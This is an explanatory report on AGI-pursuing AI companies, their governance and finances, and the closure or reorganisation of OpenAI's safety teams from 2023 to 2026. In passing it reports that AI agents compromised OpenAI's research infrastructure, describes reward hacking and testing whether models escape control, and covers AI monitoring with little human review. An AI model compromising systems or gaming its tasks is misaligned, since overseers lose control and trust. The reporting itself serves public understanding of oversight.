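# AI companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence and the reduction of their ethics and safety staff

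## AGI, the companies pursuing it and the staff who check their work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A handful of large companies say they are building one or the other, and some say the result could be catastrophic. Since 2020, many of these companies have closed, merged or shrunk the teams that study the ethics and safety of their products.

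The defining feature of AGI is generality. An AGI would be one system that could draft a contract, debug software, plan an experiment and then pick up a job it had never seen before. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any single person for at least a decade. Nobody calls it AGI, because recalling facts is only one ability. Definitions differ on whether AI must match people or exceed them, and on whether it must do so at all tasks or only most. The companies' own definitions also leave open whether the comparison is with the best human, an average one or one picked at random. People can therefore disagree about whether existing models are already AGI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models amount to a kind of AGI, while other commentators deny that anyone will ever build it.

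### Who is building it, and with whose money

The six main companies pursuing AGI vary in the terms they use. OpenAI refers to AGI in its mission, Anthropic writes of "transformative AI", and Meta and Microsoft tend to talk about superintelligence.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it finished restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors the rest. Investors supply much of its money: OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, covered a further round that November.
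- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all of it without votes, and the seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, writes Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.
- Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which pays for it out of a business that rests mostly on advertising.
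- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also lives on advertising. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes.
- Microsoft is a listed company that funds its AI work from software and cloud computing.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, merged with the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Musk's share of the votes at 84%. The ownership may soon change again, since Rao and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*, reported talks on combining SpaceX with Musk's car company.

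Some of this money returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, rent it chips, resell its models and sell competing models of their own. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power, according to Lichtenberg's account of the share prospectus. Such commitments affect safety staff because a company that owes fixed sums for computing power loses money every week it holds back a finished model.

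OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), used Twitter to explain how this form differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk's 2022 offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The public benefit form is meant to let directors refuse such an offer. Experts told Ortutay that it also gives a company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, and nobody has yet tried it on companies this valuable.

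The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the OpenAI business and can replace them at any time. At Anthropic, a trust picks four of the seven directors and can block company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). On paper, ordinary shareholders have rather little say over safety at either company.

### What the oversight staff do

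Internal oversight means the people and procedures inside a company that can examine, delay or stop a decision about developing or releasing a model. It covers several quite different jobs.

Ethics teams, often called "responsible AI" teams, work on fairness, privacy and social effects, such as whether a hiring tool marks down women or a chatbot gives out a stranger's home address. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Other staff test for catastrophic risk by trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon, break into a computer network or escape human control, and they record how far it gets. "Safety team" usually covers both these testers and the alignment researchers. Policy staff deal with governments and write the rules on what customers may do with a model. They often contribute to the safety framework, the company's published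 rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. A board safety committee, made up of directors, sits above all these staff and reviews what management has done.

Each group's options depend on when it gets to see the model. Before training starts, the company chooses the data and the size of the run, and ethics staff can object to data such as private medical records. Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) can take months, during which testers can examine unfinished versions. A bad result can justify a pause. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing in 2026 when its model Astra approached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

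After the first long stretch of training, developers shape how the model behaves, including what it refuses, how honest it is and whether it follows instructions. Alignment researchers probably have their greatest influence at this stage because they design many of the methods.

The company may then use the model internally well before any customer sees it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main set of safety rules, covers internal use, but a second framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, mostly covers models the company releases to others. This gap matters because a model can do damage before release, as an incident at OpenAI showed that summer.

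Before release, testers compare a model's results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Policy staff settle the usage rules, and the company writes a system card, its public report on the model's tests and risks. At most companies an executive then decides whether to release the model, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, can require extra safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. After release, ethics and policy staff can still track complaints and misuse and press for changes.

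Most of these people can only advise. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it, and a manager with a launch date decides what to do about it. Even people with the formal power to stop a release need time and information to use it. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full time on overseeing the company. The campaign concedes that much of the relevant information is private, so such staff may exist. All of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sit on the board of the business they oversee. However, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a stricter rule for OpenAI's directors than almost any other company has. When deciding on safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns.

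### Why ethics and safety grew apart

Ethics teams and safety teams do different jobs and come from separate research communities. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that both fields have older roots, including in technology ethics and safety engineering, but became formal fields largely from the mid-2010s, when organisations began using AI systems in earnest.

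The safety community started from alignment and has its roots in the work of the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated AGI as a threat to human survival. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into an engineering agenda that included problems such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by cheating at its task. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the field as heavily shaped by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. The ethics community grew out of older work on technology and society. It expanded when systems already in use began to do visible harm, and it has had two main conferences of its own since 2018.

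Safety and ethics researchers can interpret the same failure differently. If a hiring tool marks down women, a safety researcher would tend to say that the developers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher would ask whose past hiring decisions went into the data, who chose the objective, and who is accountable for the result.

According to Roytburg and Miller, two arguments keep ethics and safety researchers apart. Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics on the safety side object to the scope of ethics work, and find its advice difficult to act on because "justice" is hard to turn into a change in how engineers train a model. Money and rivalry also contribute, though *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cautions against treating them as the whole explanation. Alignment is hard to place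 in this division, since some people count it as a third camp and others include it in ethics or safety.

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same camp, either AI ethics or AI safety. But they sorted authors by keywords, and 51% of authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both camps, so the camps are less distinct than the first figure suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify some 3,500 papers, and it labelled 95.4% of them as disengaged from the other field. A paper on fairness in lending that never mentions AI safety counts as disengaged, and most specialised papers in any subject ignore neighbouring subjects. Among the rest, 59 papers made a serious attempt to join the two fields and 32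 attacked the other side, so hostility seems much less common than indifference, at least in print.

Bo and colleagues found a similar divide when they surveyed 93 researchers. Those with technical backgrounds collaborated across disciplines less and placed less value on studies of human subjects. The survey recruited mainly through a conference that brings both communities together, so it may well understate the divide.

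Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that the split now affects which risks companies take up and which they sideline. It also complicates any count of oversight staff, because a company can close its ethics team in the same year that it doubles its safety team, and the combined total may still grow.

### What "reduction" means

People who say a company has reduced its oversight staff may mean that fewer people do the work, or that those people make up a smaller share of all staff, which can happen even while their number rises. Or they may mean that the staff have lost independent authority because they report to someone with a stake in the launch, can no longer hold a release, or no longer see the model in time to object.

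A company can employ more safety reviewers while reducing their authority and their share of staff, as an invented example shows. Larch, an AI company with 1,000 employees, has a review team of 20 that reports to the chief executive and must approve every model before release. Larch abolishes the team without laying anyone off. It spreads the reviewers across product groups, where their new managers earn bonuses for shipping on time, and the approval requirement lapses. A year later Larch has hired four more reviewers and grown to 2,000 employees. It now has 24 reviewers instead of 20, but their share of staff has fallen from 2% to 1.2% and they have lost their authority. A newspaper could accurately report that Larch had scrapped its safety team, and Larch could accurately reply that it employed more safety staff than ever.

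A company can also reduce the number of reviewers while giving those who remain more authority. Larch would have done this if it had kept the team together, let five reviewers go and given the remaining 15 the power to halt a training run as well as a release.

The tension arises when the same company says that AGI is dangerous, pursues it, and weakens the staff who examine the danger, all at roughly the same time. A company that never called AGI dangerous may be reckless, but it is not contradicting itself. A company that loses ethics staff while hiring people to test for catastrophic risk has weakened one kind of scrutiny and strengthened another.

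Whether any company fits the description is a question of fact, but the facts may not show what it would mean if one did. A company might break up a review team because its leaders have stopped caring about the danger, or because they think reviewers do better work alongside the engineers, and the staff list would look the same either way.

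## Company documents: what the goal of building AGI means in practice

In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, which sets out the principles behind its mission and was still online in August 2026. OpenAI describes its mission there as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

That definition concerns work rather than thought, so a system with no curiosity and odd gaps in its common sense would qualify if it did most paid jobs better than people do. But OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or the number of occupations, or whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, AGI requires capable robots. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as covering cognitive tasks that AI performs as well as a human or better, which removes the need for robots and requires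 AI only to match people rather than outperform them. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a 2024 web page, defines AGI more loosely as systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

Google's cloud division has a stricter definition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes its explanation that AGI "can perform any intellectual task that a human can", so a single failure would disqualify a system. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, instead proposes a scale on which no single moment counts as success. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper placed the ChatGPT of the time one level below competent.

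Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks with the tools of a remote employee, and run as millions of copies. This is a much higher standard than the Charter's, since a system could outperform the average accountant and still fall far short.

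The other three companies describe a purpose but set no threshold. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them reach their own goals. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays in the service of people. xAI's original aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. SpaceX's share prospectus includes similar language alongside the goal of making life multiplanetary, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*.

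A system might do the jobs of most programmers, lawyers and accountants better than they do but be unable to plan an original physics experiment. It could qualify as AGI under the Charter, depending on how one counts work. It would not meet Google Cloud's definition of AGI or Amodei's description of powerful AI, but it would rank fairly high on DeepMind's scale. Meta, Microsoft and xAI could decide for themselves whether to call it AGI. Some researchers think AGI is a bad research goal partly because it is so hard to define.

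When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A year earlier, such talk could have set off a dispute over billions of dollars.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contracts

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore have no commercial rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this condition through seven years of announcements.

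The companies signed another agreement in 2023 but did not publish it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that under the agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to a summary by The Decoder, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, a requirement that resembles the Charter's definition.

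The profit test makes more sense as a repayment term than as a measure of intelligence, since a brilliant system that nobody would pay for would fail it. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and the test let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay investors up to the cap. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so those rights looked secure for years.

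Microsoft was reportedly worried because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune described this power as leverage OpenAI could use to end or change Microsoft's rights.

On 28 October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A good deal still depended on the answer:

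- Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service, Azure, remained the only outlet for OpenAI's developer interface, until AGI.
- OpenAI went on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power, but those limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

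The panel's job was to settle a commercial question, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. This is presumably why the companies wanted outsiders to judge. In the announcement, they did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply. Nor did they commit to slowing down, telling a regulator or running extra safety tests once the panel had confirmed AGI. The only reference to safety was that Microsoft's rights to later models came "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not define.

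In February 2026 the companies jointly confirmed that the contractual definition and the procedure still stood, but two months later they rewrote the deal. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

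That announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and the technology site The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are probably right, though the full contract is private. If so, OpenAI can now declare AGI without Microsoft losing anything, and no outside panel has to agree.

### The mission statement in the tax filings

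American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return called Form 990. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) compared the nine forms OpenAI's nonprofit has filed and found that it had changed the description six times.

In the filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to share its plans openly. It dropped the promise of openness in the filing for 2018. In 2021 OpenAI stopped writing about helping the world build AI and wrote that its own mission was to build general-purpose AI, with the goal of developing safe technology and deploying it responsibly. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, it described AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, OpenAI described its mission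 in a single sentence, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The latest statement is the first that does not mention safety. Gioino writes that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but the wordings in the same article include it only in 2022 and 2023. The older versions all contain the word "safe".

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, takes it as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. OpenAI says the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". The change is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks, because the new sentence is almost word for word the opening of the mission in the company's 2018 Charter. In 2025, OpenAI copied that half of the mission and left out the part about building "safe and beneficial" AGI.

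The other deletion, of the phrase about financial return, may be more telling. OpenAI dropped the phrase in its filing for 2024. That year it accepted $6.6 billion from investors on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company restructured, and the phrase would have been hard to defend after that.

Ebrahim also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it. The argument has some merit because OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, so its wording limits their duty. A director who wanted to delay a model would have to argue that releasing it would not benefit humanity. That is easy if the model can help design a pathogen, but harder if the harm is slow and disputed, such as users growing dependent on a chatbot. A court might well interpret "benefits all of humanity"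 to include safety anyway.

### What the goal directs

OpenAI argues in its Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. By this reasoning, concern about AGI is a reason to build it quickly, and spending on larger models serves the mission.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributes the spending to a belief in universal prosperity. The October 2025 deal with Microsoft alone committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. SpaceX spent $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending on AI in the first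 quarter of 2026, while its AI business lost $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

Sums like these make sense only if future revenue is very large. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it had identified a potential market of $28.5 trillion, most of it business uses of AI, TechRepublic reported. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. It is hard to see how anyone could sell that much AI unless it did a large part of the world's paid work, so SpaceX is more or less assuming something like the Charter's AGI. The same reasoning applies to hiring. Felstead cites a report that Meta offered one Apple researcher more than $200 million.

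Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 describes both the company's ambition and the dangers of its technology. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in the SpaceX filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

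Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and thought Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as normal as possible. The page count does not refute this, because companies selling shares have to disclose their risks, and many of the 93 pages concern ordinary matters such as keeping key staff. The business plan is better evidence of priorities. As Mowshowitz reads it, the plan centres on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic is therefore telling investors that its models may advance faster than its safety work, and also that it must not let rivals build AI faster.

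### The automated research intern

Closing the loop is also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors. OpenAI has set dates for progress towards this. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these aims as the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

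On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing code. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By November the ratio had reached 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could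 replace. The time an agent runs counts towards the total even if it finds nothing.

Success rates are more informative. They generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced. OpenAI also published no pass mark for the intern, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed. Still, the definition allows for human direction, and outside testing also suggests that models can handle long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by the outside evaluator METR that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. It seems fair to describe what OpenAI had as an intern that needs supervision for a task of a few days.

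OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, but admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety research will keep pace. Years earlier, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it important that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases", and in 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superintelligence. The September figures cover research as a whole and do not separate safety work from capability work, so nobody can use them to check whether the ratio has risen.

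The company documents include an unusual measurement of what happens to research when a company restricts a model for safety reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it meant to release. Computing power for this kind of training fell sharply. Then on 7 August, early signs of dangerous hacking ability led OpenAI to confine Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The other models had much more computing power to begin with, so their increase offset about 85% of the drop.

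The August restriction may have made Astra safer to work on, which was its purpose, but it hardly reduced the computing power in use. OpenAI acknowledges that restricted computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A safety team can therefore win a restriction on one model without slowing the company.

Automation is also changing who checks AI agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week as potentially harmful, and that people review about 50 of them. They also report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. People still make the major decisions about training and release at both companies. Apollo warns that competition will eventually push companies to hand over those decisions too, but this is a forecast, and Apollo's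 figures come from voluntary reports in which each company chooses its own measures. Even so, a count of human reviewers now covers only part of the review that takes place.

### Pledges to hold back

OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise does not depend on rivals making the same one, but OpenAI decides how close the rival is and whether its values are good enough.

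In the principles of April 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This statement covers more dangers than the Charter's pledge, but it doesn't specify what would trigger such cooperation or promise that OpenAI would stop competing. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found the newer one's requests to wider society vague.

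Competition law could make either promise harder to keep. Felstead lists an agreed pause as one useful way for AI companies to cooperate, but agreements between rivals to limit what they produce are a standard antitrust concern. Felstead argues that even the possibility of legal action may put companies off cooperating, and wants the US government to make clear what it allows.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November Pachocki called for limits across the industry, with a measure called perplexity as the shared yardstick, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry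 Limits on AI Development* (2026) described it as only part of the basis for the limits. The formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of pieces in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives the right piece a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower scores are better. The attraction is that developers already track this quantity, since the first long stretch of training consists of pushing its logarithm down.

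Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in a post called *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding", according to passages quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

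A limit based on perplexity would be easy to game. Companies normally want high scores, but under a limit a company would want its model to score worse at predicting text than it could. It could leave text resembling the test out of the training data and lose little of the ability that matters. A company that had reached the limit could also keep training its model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful hacking or research, and the model could become far more capable without predicting ordinary text any better.

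Even with a perfect measure, it would be unclear what each company would do alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic commits in its prospectus to hosting outside evaluators, but the rest of its plan for pacing AI development depends on the whole industry taking part. Altman and Brockman also want the limits to apply to every leading company. Their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control does not depend on other companies, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a given system surrendered that control.

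### What the documents leave out

Some of these documents deserve more trust than others. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, and a contract binds whoever signs it. It would be hard to sue OpenAI for departing from a blog post, and Altman promises only to be transparent when the company's principles change, not to keep them. But the documents with the most legal force are often private. Anyone could read the Charter's definition of AGI for years, while the public learned of the $100 billion test only because The Information obtained documents meant for investors.

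A company's lobbying can also conflict with its official statements. When OpenAI's leaders called for restraint in September 2026, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

Even a candid document rarely shows how people reached a decision. OpenAI's computing records show that it paused training on some models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. They don't show whether its safety staff asked for the pause or wanted a longer one, or whether executives would have agreed to it if a rival had been about to release a better model.

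## Case record: safety and ethics teams at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI has had four teams whose main job was to prepare for AGI or for severe risks from its models. It closed Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in early 2026. Accounts differ on whether it closed the Preparedness team in July 2026 or reorganised it. OpenAI also merged its safety and research organisations that month and lost its only dedicated ethicist.

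The public mostly learned of these changes from journalists or departing staff, and OpenAI's explanations are usually a sentence or two long. The record is therefore fairly good on dates and job titles but poor on what happened to the work afterwards.

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that existing methods depended on people judging what a model does, which they could not do reliably for a system much smarter than themselves.

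Their plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it at huge scale. They would have to train it on work too difficult for people to evaluate, so they hoped other AI systems would help. They would then search the trained system automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. As a final check, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their methods detected them.

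The Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed. Some had come from OpenAI's earlier alignment team, so creating Superalignment added fewer than 25 safety staff, and closing it did not necessarily mean that all 25 left the company or stopped working on safety. The team did research and had no announced role in release decisions. Other staff handled the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT.

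The team was unusual because OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that, based on anonymous accounts from six people familiar with its work.

According to one of them, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the pledge could have meant any of these:

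- 20 units in each of the four years, or 80 in total
- 5 units in each year, or 20 in total
- 1 or 2 units a year for three years, then 14 to 17 in the fourth

The most generous version would have provided four times as much computing power as the others. All of them would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total, because the company tied the pledge to the capacity it had in July 2023. If that capacity had doubled every year, 5 units would have been 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

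OpenAI also did not make clear who would get the computing power. It promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Leike made a similar distinction between the problem and the team that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI could therefore count alignment work done elsewhere in the company toward its promise.

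In practice, the Superalignment team got its computing power from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among the others who took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it could not pursue its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

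On the available evidence, OpenAI did not give the team what most readers of the announcement would have expected. It closed the team, its main effort under the pledge, less than a quarter of the way through the four years, and the computing figures it published in September 2026 don't separate safety research from other uses. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the wording allows so much. The company could argue that it has not, since the four years end only in July 2027, but the early closure and the lack of separate figures would make that a weak defence.

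The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, and that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. That would mean a public promise had depended on Sutskever's standing with Altman. Another source said the shortage dated from the start, which would mean OpenAI was under-resourcing the team even while its own chief scientist led it.

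Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other parts of the company. By August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to an estimate in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike by describing a different approach to safety, one that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was also sympathetic to the change. The approach has some merit, since researchers can run experiments on a model that exists. But OpenAI had founded Superalignment because it expected methods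 that work on existing models to fail on much smarter ones, and more testing of existing models does not replace research on that problem.

OpenAI also created its Safety and Security Committee that May to advise the board on critical safety decisions. Altman was one of its first members. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. The committee gained the power to halt releases, which the Superalignment team never had.

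### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team worked on safeguards for advanced AI and examined whether OpenAI and the wider world could cope with AGI. It also drew up OpenAI's five-stage scale for describing progress in AI. Like the Superalignment team, it had no known power over releases. Its influence rested largely on its leader, Miles Brundage, who had been at the company for more than six years.

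Brundage resigned in October 2024 and said in his announcement that OpenAI was closing the team and moving its members to other departments. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* quotes no reason from the company but reports two interpretations from critics, that OpenAI no longer expected advanced AI soon or that it was being irresponsible. The first is hard to believe, since Altman was still saying AGI was imminent. Managers may instead have thought other departments could do the work.

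Brundage's statement that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI received most of the attention. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, he later clarified that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that whether the company would be ready in time was a separate question. Still, if its leaders agree that OpenAI isn't ready, the company has an obvious use for a readiness team.

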